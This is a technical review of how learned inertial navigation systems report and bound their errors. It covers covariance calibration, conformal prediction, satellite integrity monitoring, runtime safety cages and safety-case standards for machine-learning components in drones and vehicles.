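In *MAC-I²*, Fei, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to correct IMU readings and estimate their noise. Their system propagates this noise estimate through the strapdown integration and combines the result with camera measurements. Its covariance tended to be overconfident on unseen recordings, even though they had trained the network with the likelihood loss.

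To correct this, Fei and colleagues split the training recordings in two. They trained the whole network on one part, then froze everything except the components that set the covariance and trained those on the other part. This fitted the covariance to errors on recordings that the rest of the network had not seen. On five test flights, the average error rose roughly in step with the reported uncertainty, while AirIMU, an earlier network of this kind, remained overconfident.

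Standard integration begins each segment with zero covariance, but the paper found that the real error rises sharply at first and then grows slowly. Its network therefore learns a nonzero starting covariance.

The split corrects for the difference between training errors and errors on similar new recordings. The test flights came from EuRoC, which covers one type of drone in a few indoor spaces. A different drone or a new kind of flight could make the covariance wrong again. Comparing average errors also reveals little about the rare large ones.

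### A wrong covariance that improves the path

*ALIVE-LIO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned velocity to support a laser scanner. In a long, smooth tunnel, the scanner cannot measure how far it has moved along the tunnel because every section looks the same. The system then passes the network's velocity to its Kalman filter only for the directions in which the scanner cannot measure motion.

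The network's reported covariance increases during difficult motion. Averaged over all the recordings, it was 2.4 times as large during fast rotation as during slow rotation, which makes the standard deviation only about 55% larger. The speed error was around 0.2 m/s in smooth motion and 0.78 m/s on the most aggressive recording, almost four times as large. The two comparisons group the data differently, but they suggest that the covariance did not grow enough to match the error.

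Kim and colleagues also calculated a normalized squared error that should average 1. It was 1.05 on one recording, 0.40 and 0.17 on two others, and between 5.19 and 112.86 on the rest. The reported covariances therefore appeared far too large on some recordings and far too small on others. The recordings do not all test the same network, because the team trained separate networks for cars. The calculation also measures error as the difference between the network's velocity and the filter's, and the filter is least reliable in the directions tested, so some of the high values may reflect errors in the filter.

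Before using the covariance, the system multiplies it by 0.01. This raises every score a hundredfold and makes the covariance overconfident on every recording they examined. They tried several factors on three recordings, with these ATEs:

| Factor applied to the covariance | Handheld, along a tunnel | Handheld, facing the tunnel wall | Car in a tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.87 m | 7.85 m | 148.17 m |
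| 0.1 | 11.25 m | 7.34 m | 71.01 m |
| 0.01 (used) | 12.69 m | 8.73 m | 53.05 m |
| 0.001 | 12.81 m | 10.75 m | 56.73 m |

On the car recording, the network's covariance was already too small, yet making it a hundred times smaller reduced the position error by almost two thirds. This happened because the gain depends on the ratio of the filter's covariance to the network's. Before that change, the filter's covariance was so small by comparison that the network's output had almost no effect on the estimate.

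The same effect occurs with the trolley on a rail. A predicted variance of 6 m² and a measurement variance of 2 m² give a gain of 0.75. Dividing both variances by 100, to 0.06 and 0.02 m², leaves the gain and the position estimate unchanged, but the reported variance falls from 1.5 to 0.015 m². A small ATE is therefore not evidence that the covariance is realistic. Kim and colleagues call their factor heuristic and leave a more principled choice to future work.

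### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on the next one, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian or that the network is good. It needs a calibration set of $N$ runs with known true motion, none of which the engineer has used for training. Each run gets a score $R$, such as its largest position error. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

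$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. The score of a new run will be no larger than this value with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose the largest errors on nine calibration walks are 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9, 3.4, 4.6 and 7.5 m. For $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so the bound is the eighth-smallest error, 4.6 m. If a tenth walk is no different in kind from the other nine, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest and therefore within the bound.

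The score can also use the network's reported uncertainty. Suppose the score $R$ is the error divided by the reported standard deviation, and the eighth smallest score is 2.5. A reported standard deviation of 0.8 m then gives a bound of 2 m, and one of 2 m gives a bound of 5 m. The guarantee holds even if the reported values are poor, but the bounds will then be unnecessarily wide for many runs.

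### What the bound leaves out

The proof requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent walks drawn from the same population under the same conditions meet this requirement. If the device is calibrated on office workers and then used by firefighters, the runs are not exchangeable, and the formula includes no check for this.

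Readings from one walk also don't count as separate calibration runs, because their errors are correlated. Several walks by one person have a similar problem if other people will use the device.

The stated probability is an average over runs. If one walk in ten includes stairs, a 90% bound could hold on every flat walk and fail on every walk with stairs. It would then be of little use to someone whose walks usually include stairs.

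Very small failure probabilities need enormous calibration sets. With nine walks and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula gives $k = 10$, but there is no tenth score. A finite bound requires

$$N \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which is 19 runs for a failure probability of 5% and 9,999,999 for 10⁻⁷, the kind of probability that aviation attaches to a protection level. At five minutes each, ten million walks would take 95 years of continuous recording. The 42.7 hours of RoNIN data would make about 512 such walks, enough for a failure probability of about 0.2% if they were all exchangeable and none had gone into training. Counting each of the 100 people only once raises this to about 1%.

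Even ten million runs, the minimum sample size, can give a bound that is too small, because at that size the bound is the largest error in the calibration set, and the set may happen to contain unusually small errors. If the runs are independent, there is about a 37% chance that the bound fails more often than once in ten million uses. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30 million runs.

### Calibrating a Kalman filter's error regions

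*Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) applies this method to a filter's covariance. In the simplest version, the score is in effect the NEES. A standard 95% region for a three-dimensional position contains every point with a NEES below 7.81. The calibrated region has the same shape but replaces 7.81 with the $k$-th smallest NEES from the calibration runs. Two other versions use a neural network to learn a different shape for the region before calibration.

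One proven guarantee covers the state at each moment separately, and a second covers the whole path by using the largest score in each run. The difference matters because if 95% regions failed independently of one another at 100 moments, fewer than 1% of paths would stay inside them throughout. An engineer could also cover the whole path by making the allowed failure probability at each moment 100 times smaller, but with a 5% limit for the path, this needs at least 1,999 calibration runs instead of 19.

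Weisman and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems, none of them inertial. In one test, the filter used a wrong equation of motion, and its nominal 95% intervals missed the true state 91% of the time. After calibration, the intervals missed 4.9% of the time but were three times as wide. One of the versions with a learned shape missed almost as rarely, with intervals only 1.3 times as wide as the originals. In a linear system with Gaussian noise and a correct filter model, calibration changed the width by only 1%.

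The simulations satisfied exchangeability because the same equations generated the calibration and test runs. The guarantee also covers only the duration of the calibration runs, which is a serious limit for inertial navigation because position error grows with time. Calibration on five-minute walks provides no bound for the sixth minute. Some conformal methods adjust their bounds after each prediction, but they need the true value afterwards, and a navigation system without position fixes never receives it.

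### Bounds on a path and a map

*Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies such bounds to simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while using it to estimate its own position. The method puts a conformal bound around each three-dimensional point that the robot's sensors measure. It then represents every uncertainty as a set with flat faces and calculates which robot poses and map points are compatible with all the measurements.

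If every input set contains the true value, every output set provably does too. The proof requires no Gaussian assumption or linear approximation, because when an exact set is too hard to calculate, the method uses a larger one that encloses it. In six simulated trials of pose estimation, the calculated sets contained all 1,000 sampled poses compatible with the measurements. The sets from an earlier method, which approximates the exact set from the inside, contained between 10% and 87% of the sampled poses.

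If a pose depends on 100 points and the input set for each point is wrong 1% of the time, all 100 sets are correct only about 37% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors are not independent, there may be no useful guarantee. Guaranteeing a correct bound on the pose 95% of the time without assuming independence would require each set to be correct 99.95% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues also assume that the sensor, software and environment in use are of the same kind as those in calibration. If the robot wrongly detects a return to a known place, the sets can shrink until they exclude its true position. Sometimes they become empty, which reveals the mistake.

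Their system uses a camera or laser scanner to recognize points it has already mapped, so its uncertainty can shrink again. A phone with only an IMU cannot do this. Even if an engineer could guarantee that the error in every one-second displacement was at most 5 cm, the errors could add up to as much as 30 m after ten minutes.

### Measured, guaranteed or neither

The error rates for TLIO and VeloBins were measured on the tested recordings. They support predictions about similar recordings, but they do not guarantee a maximum error on any particular new run.

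Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over exchangeable runs, up to the calibrated duration. Containment in SLAM is guaranteed if every input set is correct. These conditions have to be justified separately, and for a person walking somewhere new with a phone, that may be harder than calculating the bound.

The variance that a network outputs for a motion unlike its training data has not been checked against real errors and is not guaranteed to match them. The same is true of a covariance that an engineer has rescaled to improve the estimated path, unless someone then tests it against real errors. A filter can still use such numbers as weights, but an operator should not use them to decide how close a drone may fly to a wall.

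## Can errors be bounded or caught while the system runs?

A conformal bound is calculated from runs recorded before deployment, so it cannot adjust to a fault that first appears in use. Aircraft satellite receivers can respond to such faults because they compare their measurements with one another at every position fix and calculate how large an error that comparison could have missed. A phone with a single IMU lacks the redundant measurements and the credible list of possible faults that this method needs.

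### Alert limits and protection levels

A satellite receiver measures its distance to each satellite, offset by the error of its own clock. It must solve for four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), so it needs four satellites. According to *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM*, a fifth satellite lets it detect a faulty satellite, and a sixth lets it exclude it. This self-check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

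The alert limit is the largest position error an operation can tolerate. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on a newer form of the method, gives limits of 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally for one type of landing approach. The integrity risk, here the probability of exceeding either limit without an alert within six seconds, must be below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach.

The same approach has a separate accuracy requirement that 95% of vertical errors be below 4 m. Suppose a receiver is wrong by 3 m on 999 approaches and by 300 m on the thousandth, and raises no alert. It meets the accuracy requirement, but its integrity risk is 5,000 times the limit.

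A receiver in flight can't measure its true error, so it compares the alert limit with a protection level, a bound on the error that holds with the required probability. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) explains that the system becomes unavailable when the protection level exceeds the alert limit, whatever the actual error is. The pilot then has to rely on other instruments. A protection level that is larger than necessary is safe, but it makes the system unavailable more often.

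### Faults that leave no residual

*Advanced RAIM* illustrates the basic test with two sensors that measure the same position. Suppose each has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 m, and they read 0 m and 10 m. The best estimate is the average, 5 m. If neither sensor were faulty, the difference divided by √2 would follow a standard normal distribution. Here it is about 7, so at least one sensor is almost certainly faulty. If both sensors had the same 10 m fault, they would agree, and the average would be wrong by about 10 m.

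The same thing can happen with any number of measurements. Let $z$ be the measurements, scaled so that their noise $n$ has unit variance, and let $f$ be the fault:

$$z = Hx + n + f, \qquad \hat x = H^{+} z, \qquad H^{+} = (H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}$$

The residual is the part of the measurements that the estimate fails to explain:

$$r = z - H\hat x = (I - HH^{+})(n + f)$$

Suppose the fault looks exactly like a change $\delta$ in the position, so that $f = H\delta$. Since $H^{+}H = I$, the estimate moves by $\delta$, while the fault's contribution to the residual is $H\delta - H\delta = 0$. Because $\delta$ can be any size, no finite protection level covers every possible fault.

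RAIM therefore needs a list of fault hypotheses, such as "satellite 3 is faulty", with a probability for each. Civil aviation has usually assumed that only one satellite fails at a time, according to Navipedia. *Advanced RAIM* also covers "wide" faults, which affect many satellites of one constellation at once. Wrong data about the Earth's orientation, for example, could produce measurements that agree with one another but give the wrong position. Wide faults have occurred twice in Russia's GLONASS system. A receiver can guard against them by also using a constellation with a different ground control system, because aviation treats simultaneous wide faults in two constellations as rare enough to ignore.

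### The largest error the test could miss

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, give the protection level for one coordinate $j$ as

$$\text{PL}_j = \Big(\max_S\, g_{S,j}\Big)\,\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma_j, \qquad g_{S,j} = \max_f \frac{|e_j^{\top}H^{+}f|}{\lVert (I - HH^{+})f \rVert}$$

The slope $g_{S,j}$ is the error that a fault causes in the estimate, divided by the residual it leaves, for the worst fault possible under hypothesis $S$. (The vector $e_j$ picks out coordinate $j$.) The number $\bar\lambda$ is the size of the largest fault that the test could miss too often, measured by the residual it leaves. The last term covers ordinary noise by multiplying the estimate's standard deviation $\sigma_j$ by a factor $k$ that depends on the risk budget.

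The two-sensor example now has an integrity-risk budget of 10⁻⁷, half of which goes to ordinary noise. A normal error exceeds 5.45 standard deviations, in either direction, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, so $k$ = 5.45. The average of the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.71 m, so the noise term is 3.85 m.

The other half of the budget covers faults. A fault of size $f$ in one sensor moves the average by $f/2$ and leaves a residual of $f/\sqrt2$, so the slope is 0.71. If the alarm threshold is 4.42, which noise alone exceeds once in 100,000 checks, and each sensor is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the test can be allowed to miss one fault in 4,000. This gives $\bar\lambda$ = 7.90, which corresponds to a fault of about 11 m in one sensor and an error of 5.58 m in the average. The protection level is about 9.4 m, so the system would be available for an operation with a 10 m alert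 limit but not for one with an 8 m limit.

The result depends heavily on the assumed fault rate. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that both are faulty at once is 10⁻⁸. The example ignored this probability, which is a tenth of the budget. If each sensor had a fault rate of one in 1,000, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, ten times the budget, and no protection level could be justified.

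The noise term also depends on a realistic covariance. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, tested this on a car with a satellite receiver and an IMU in Hong Kong. On their main drive, 79% of the horizontal errors were more than three times the standard deviation the estimator reported. The probable cause was slowly changing errors in the measured satellite distances, which the covariance treats as independent noise. Their protection level therefore allows for up to 2 m of bias per satellite. At the worst moment, the full protection level had a margin of 0.44 m, while a bound based on the covariance alone had no measurable margin.

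The error stayed within the full protection level at all 1,310 moments when that level was valid. But successive errors were so similar that these moments count as only about 24 independent samples horizontally and nine vertically. With no failures in 24 samples, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The road test is consistent with a risk of 10⁻⁷, as Hu and colleagues say, but it is far from enough to confirm it. The 10⁻⁷ figure has to come from the model and the assumed fault rates of 10⁻⁵ for each satellite and 10⁻⁴ for each constellation, which they took from earlier work on satellites.

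### A neural network that finds the runway

Bruvik and colleagues, from Stanford University and an Airbus subsidiary, apply the formula to a learned component. A neural network finds the corners of a runway in a camera image and reports an uncertainty for each. An ordinary least-squares calculation finds the aircraft position and orientation that best match those corners. The corners take the place of satellites, and a fault is a corner the network has misplaced.

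The four corners of the runway give eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves two coordinates for checking. That is enough to monitor for one misplaced corner, but not two. The method doesn't require knowing the network's weights, because the redundancy comes from the runway's known shape.

A simulation tested the method by adding one pixel of Gaussian noise to the true corner positions instead of running a network. With an integrity-risk budget of 10⁻⁵ and four corners, the protection level along the approach path exceeded 700 m at a distance of 2 km. It was this large because a change in distance looks almost the same as a change in pitch when the runway is seen head-on. At 1 km, the protection level was over 400 m with four corners and below 26 m with 30 points spread along the runway edges.

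If another instrument, such as an IMU, supplies the orientation, the protection level at 2 km falls to below 140 m along the path, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically. But this calculation treats the orientation as exact. A heading error of 0.1 degrees would shift the estimated sideways position by at least 3.5 m at that distance, more than the sideways protection level. An operational system would have to include the instrument's errors in the calculation.

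The most important assumption is the fault rate. Decades of monitoring support the fault rates used for satellites, but Bruvik and colleagues say no calibrated fault model exists for networks of this kind. They assume each corner is wrong with a probability of 10⁻⁴ (0.01%), independently of the others, and leave measuring the real rate to future work. If the true rate were 0.13%, two or more faults would occur together often enough to use up the whole budget.

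Independence is also doubtful, because one network estimates all the corners from one image, and glare or fog could affect several at once. If the network detected a parallel runway of the same size instead of the right one, all four corners would still be consistent with each other. The position estimate would shift to match them, leaving no inconsistency to reveal the error, as happens with a wide fault in a satellite constellation.

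*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on navigation in road tunnels, calls such a number a "candidate" bound until tests have established how often it holds and what integrity risk remains. By that standard, the runway figures are candidate bounds.

### One IMU and its network

A hybrid inertial estimator's innovation gate can compare the network's output with the integrated motion. This check provides less redundancy than it appears to, because both come from the same readings and a sensor fault can affect both.

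Even with a perfect sensor, the estimate can absorb the network's errors. Suppose the network measures velocity in several windows, each time with the same error $c$, while the IMU correctly measures the change in velocity $\Delta v_k$ since the start:

$$y_k = v_0 + \Delta v_k + c$$

Subtracting the known change from each measurement always leaves $v_0 + c$. The filter therefore estimates the starting velocity as $v_0 + c$, and the residuals are all zero. In the earlier notation, $H$ is a column of ones and $f = Hc$. If a network outputs 1.1 m/s for someone walking steadily at 1.4 m/s, this test cannot detect the error, however many windows it includes.

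There is some chance of detecting the error when the walker starts or stops. If the walker begins from a known standstill, integrating the accelerometer readings should give a speed of 1.4 m/s after two seconds, while the network outputs 1.1 m/s. But an accelerometer bias of 0.1 m/s² adds an error of 0.2 m/s in that time, so the 0.3 m/s difference would hardly stand out. A test with a threshold high enough to avoid frequent false alarms would probably miss it.

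An unfamiliar gait affects every window for as long as it lasts, so it resembles a constellation-wide fault when only one constellation is available. A designer could still list hypotheses in which the network is wrong in only one window, and the formula would produce a protection level, but the list would leave out this kind of fault. The probability of an unfamiliar gait also depends on the user, since a firefighter may crawl on every call and an office worker may rarely do so.

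In their own system, Hu and colleagues compare the combined satellite and IMU position with one calculated from the satellites alone. They use the comparison only to issue warnings, because both positions depend on the same satellite measurements. Their protection level does not cover IMU faults.

### What another sensor would add

Comparing two IMUs in the same case can reveal that one has failed, and comparing three can usually show which one. But if the same network processes their data, an unfamiliar motion will probably cause the same error in each estimate. Checking the network's motion prior requires a source that measures movement on a different principle.

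| Added source | Error it could reveal | Error it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second IMU, same network | A failed or badly calibrated sensor | A motion that misleads the network |
| IMU on the foot with zero-velocity updates | A wrong walking speed | Standing on a moving walkway |
| Barometer | A wrong vertical speed on stairs | Horizontal errors |
| Wheel encoders | A wrong vehicle speed | A constant heading error |
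| Laser scanner with a surveyed map | A wrong position or heading | Landmarks matched to the wrong places on the map |

A foot-mounted IMU is a good check on a phone's neural network because its zero-velocity updates don't rely on a learned link between gait and speed. But sources that differ in hardware and method can still fail together. On a moving walkway, both methods give zero speed for a person standing still.

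A map lets engineers list the likely faults. *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU* (2023) presents a filter that locates a vehicle from landmarks seen by a laser scanner, tested with six upright cylinders in a laboratory. The main fault the paper considers is matching the cylinders to the wrong places on the map. Six visible landmarks can be matched in 720 ways, of which 719 are wrong. The filter uses the IMU to predict where each landmark should appear and chooses the matching that fits best. Because the number of possible mistakes is finite, an engineer can calculate an upper limit on the risk of choosing a wrong matching. Better IMU predictions lower that risk.

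The IMU's role in this method is much easier to analyse than learned inertial odometry. But the method needs a reliable map and recognizable landmarks, and the phone and drone networks are most useful where those are missing.

### A safety cage around learned positioning

Some systems monitor a learned component without calculating a protection level for the result. Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, in *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, describe VAIPOSA, a car navigation system developed with European Space Agency funding. (GNSS means satellite navigation, and PNT means positioning, navigation and timing.) One part calculates position from satellites. The other uses neural networks to find and match features in images from two cameras, and calculates from the matched features how the car has moved. A Kalman filter combines the two results.

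The safety cage is a set of monitors that gives each source a weight between 0 and 1. It blocks the camera estimate completely if an image stays frozen for two seconds, and the satellite estimate if its protection level stays above a limit based on the width of the road. If it blocks both, it sends an alarm to the vehicle's controller. In poor light, it switches to a different network for finding image features.

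When no such rule applies, the cage sets the weights gradually, using a curve of the form

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - c)}}$$

where $k$ controls how steep the curve is. For one of the camera monitors, $x$ is the number of image features divided by its average over the last ten steps, and $c$ = 0.5. The weight therefore falls to one half when the number of features is half its recent average. Two further monitors track the processing time and the reported covariance, and the cage uses the lowest of the three weights.

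These monitors respond to sudden changes. If the number of features fell by 2% at every step, the ratio would stay at about 0.9 and the weight would remain high, but at five steps a second, 90% of the features would be gone after 23 seconds. A fixed minimum number of features would catch this gradual loss.

Gomez and colleagues tested the system in 360 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, each with one injected fault, such as a loss of satellites or a black or frozen camera image. The table summarizes the scenarios' root-mean-square trajectory errors in metres.

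| Configuration | Median scenario | Mean | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cage | 4.86 | 8.51 | 83.77 |
| Fixed weights | 6.10 | 23.39 | 660.28 |
| Cameras only | 16.24 | 68.32 | 1,094.30 |
| Satellites only | 20.14 | 62.73 | 3,139.90 |

Compared with fixed weights, the cage reduced the median error by 20% and the mean error by 64%, so its main benefit was avoiding very large errors. It did not avoid all of them. By another measure, the median error within a scenario, the worst result was 75 m with the cage and 23 m with fixed weights. The published results include trajectory errors but not how often the monitors missed a fault or raised a false alarm.

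The evidence in the paper is narrower than the conclusion on the VAIPOSA team's website, which says the project demonstrated that AI can be part of a safety-critical navigation system under a verifiable supervisor. All the tests were simulations with a limited set of faults, and Gomez and colleagues tuned the thresholds on some of the test scenarios. The system has no IMU and doesn't calculate a protection level for its combined position, though the team plans to add both.

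The cage is also "verifiable" only in a limited sense. Because the cut-off rules are formal statements, software can check exactly whether the system obeys them. That check shows that the cage will respond to an image frozen for two seconds, but not that it will respond to a sharp image in which the network has matched the wrong features.

### Verified fallbacks and learned ones

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance, unverified component with a simpler, verified fallback. A monitor switches to the fallback when the first component misbehaves, so an engineer can leave the complicated component unverified as long as the monitor, the switch and the fallback are sound. Gomez and colleagues list Simplex among the predecessors of their safety cage and cite a 2001 article on it by Lui Sha.

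A runtime monitor has to act while the fallback can still keep the system safe. For a flight controller, the monitor can check whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe range of speeds and angles. Monitoring a position estimator is harder, because measuring the estimate's error would require the true position.

An airliner's uncorrected inertial solution is close to a Simplex fallback because it keeps working when the satellite corrections fail. On a cheap IMU, the equivalent is plain integration, which is easy to analyse but soon becomes inaccurate. With the example biases of 0.01 m/s² and 0.01 degrees per second, the position error reaches 5 m after about 21 seconds, even with no initial error. That may be long enough for a drone to brake and hover or for a robot to stop, but not for either to finish its task. If the monitor reacts late and the fallback starts with a velocity error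 of 0.3 m/s, the position error after 21 seconds is about 11 m.

Learned inertial odometry often serves as a backup for other sensors. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Odometry via Hierarchical Adaptation*, present Super Odometry, which normally navigates with cameras and a laser scanner. The system stops using either of these if its contribution stays below 10% for two to four seconds, a threshold they chose by experiment. If both fail, for instance in dense smoke, a neural network that uses only the IMU takes over. They trained the network on more than 100 hours of data from vehicles, robots, drones and people.

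Zhao and colleagues call the network a "fail-safe solution". In a Simplex design, engineers can guarantee the behaviour of the fail-safe part. Here, an unverified network takes over when the system has lost the sensors that could have revealed the network's mistakes.

In a test of the handover, an all-terrain vehicle drove figure-eights through smoke and clear air. The network had been trained on data from a small ground vehicle. Before the all-terrain vehicle entered the smoke, the system adapted the network using 45 seconds of its own position estimates from clear air. The system then shifted smoothly between the laser scanner and the network several times. The paper shows the resulting path and map but gives no position error for this test.

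Stronger evidence comes from a separate test in which a legged robot walked 2,966 m through more than 13 difficult conditions, including dense smoke, and its final position estimate was off by only 0.2 m. The system did not correct its path by recognizing places it had already visited, so a large error in the smoke would probably have remained at the end. But the cameras or the laser scanner worked for most of the route, and this was a single run.

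Using a network in smoke is reasonable if the alternative is plain integration, which would soon be much less accurate. The risk is that the vehicle will keep relying on its position estimate as much as before. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the network performs poorly in conditions unlike its training data, and smoke can change how a vehicle moves. A driver who can't see may brake or creep forward, and 45 seconds of normal driving may include neither.

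Saad Saoud and colleagues also propose a check for the return to normal sensors. After a tunnel, a vehicle should accept satellite positions only once several in a row agree with its own prediction, the map and its recent motion. This protects against false satellite fixes, but it will also reject correct ones if the vehicle's estimate has drifted further than its covariance indicates. They recommend treating lasting disagreement as a reason to trust the whole system less, instead of assuming that either source is right.

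A system like Super Odometry could also measure its network's error shortly before a failure, while the cameras and laser scanner still work, by comparing the network's estimates with theirs on the same vehicle and the same IMU. Zhao and colleagues use this period to adapt the network. If the system kept some of the data out of the adaptation as a test, it could use the measured error to limit how long or how fast the vehicle drives on the network alone. That error would still be measured in clear air, so it may differ from the error after the other sensors fail.

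## What would a safety case for a learned navigation component have to argue?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Safety engineers use it to explain why the evidence from tests, proofs, monitors and fallbacks justifies using a navigation system for that purpose. A Kalman filter and a neural network have to meet the same safety requirement, but their safety cases have different weak points.

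### Claims, argument and evidence

Take a delivery drone that cruises at 5 m/s and navigates with a satellite receiver and a cheap IMU. Tall buildings along its route can block the satellite signal for up to 20 seconds. The drone has no camera or laser scanner, and a position error of more than 15 m could put it into a wall. Its safety case has to support the claim that, in any outage of up to 20 seconds, the horizontal position error stays below 15 m, except with an acceptably small probability. (The numbers are illustrative.)

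*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers usually divide a large claim into smaller ones to support separately. For the drone, one smaller claim might be that no satellite outage on the route lasts longer than 20 seconds, with a survey of satellite reception as evidence.

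A safety case also includes the conditions under which it holds. If a new building lengthens the outage to 40 seconds, the drone's safety case no longer applies, even though nothing on the drone has changed.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, adapts this structure to machine learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers decide which safety requirement the network must meet, turn it into a measurable requirement on the network's output, and justify their choice of data. They then train the network and record their decisions, test it on data kept out of development, and check that it still works on the final hardware. Each stage adds claims and evidence to the safety case.

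Their worked example is a camera system that detects stop signs. It must find a sign in 95% of the frames taken from within 80 m and estimate its position to within 1.2 m. The developers translate this into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, and must then show that a network with this score meets the original requirements.

The drone's developers face the same problem. To keep the position error below 15 m, the network must keep its average velocity error below about 0.56 m/s in every 20-second outage, as calculated below. An average error of 0.35 m/s over a whole dataset does not establish this, because the error could be much higher in a few outages.

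AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the stop-sign example, the images came from Germany but the car was meant for British roads, so the developers had to remove irrelevant signs. Completeness is harder to achieve. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. A drone's list would include wind, payload, propeller wear, temperature and how the IMU is mounted, and the developers could still overlook a condition that matters.

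Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to justify these data criteria on safety grounds and how to define precise metrics for a network's safety requirements. AMLAS gives the drone's developers a list of what to argue, but they still have to find a convincing argument that their test flights represent future ones.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case and prescribes topics that the case must address. Its scope includes lightweight drones, according to OECD's *ANSI/UL 4600*. The standard covers machine-learning functions, but UL says it sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable levels of risk, so the drone's maker would have to justify both the 15 m limit and the acceptable probability of exceeding it.

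The standard also uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added autonomous trucks and defined one form of indicator more precisely.

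### Software rules that trained weights do not fit

The best-known rules for aviation software are in DO-178C. Under it, developers write requirements for the system, refine them into detailed requirements for the software, and trace every piece of code to one of the software requirements. They test the software against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

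A Kalman filter fits this process well. A requirement can specify the formula for the gain, and a reviewer can check the code against that formula. The process noise $Q$ is fitted, but a reviewer can trace it to a measurement of the sensor.

The code that runs a neural network is also easy to trace, because it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no requirement determines whether a particular weight is 0.137 or 0.142. Code coverage hardly helps, because a test with one second of IMU readings can run almost every line of the program while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles other flights.

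The European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly says, in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking system requirements down into smaller ones (EASA, 2026). The difficulty is that a network has no written description of the correct output, not that its output is random. A network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same readings, although EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a page from a European aviation standards body, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

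EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE have been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, named both ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE now lists the draft's target as December 31, 2026, and plans to publish supporting information and example uses in mid-2027.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, the agency published its first proposed AI regulations, for AI that assists or cooperates with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

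In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its AI concept paper, which adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no human user present. A drone that flies through an outage without a pilot's help would probably fall under this guidance rather than the proposed regulations. As of late 2026, its maker therefore has drafts to work from but no finished aviation standard for the network.

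### Three designs for the same outage

The simplest design uses a physics-based filter alone, which has only the strapdown equations to rely on during the outage. The drift formulas turn limits on the errors at the start of the outage into a limit on the position error at its end:

| Error when the signal disappears | Assumed limit | Position error after 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 m | 2.0 m |
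| Velocity | 0.1 m/s | 2.0 m |
| Tilt | 0.1° | 3.4 m |
| Accelerometer bias | 0.01 m/s² | 2.0 m |
| Gyroscope bias | 0.01°/s | 2.3 m |
| All in the same direction | | 11.7 m |

This leaves 3.3 m for sensor noise and other small errors. Each row is a claim that engineers can test separately, for instance by recording a stationary IMU at different temperatures.

The weak point is the velocity error when the outage begins. Satellite signals often reflect off buildings before they disappear, and the filter may use the resulting wrong fixes to correct its velocity. If the velocity error is 0.3 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s, the total rises to 15.7 m and the claim fails. The developers therefore need evidence from places where reception gets worse gradually, not only from flights in which someone switches off a good signal.

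In the second design, a network feeds velocity measurements to the filter. The safety case also has to argue that the network's reported covariance is realistic, that its errors are not too strongly correlated from one window to the next, and that the innovation gate rejects harmful outputs. If these claims do not hold, the network could make the filter's estimate worse.

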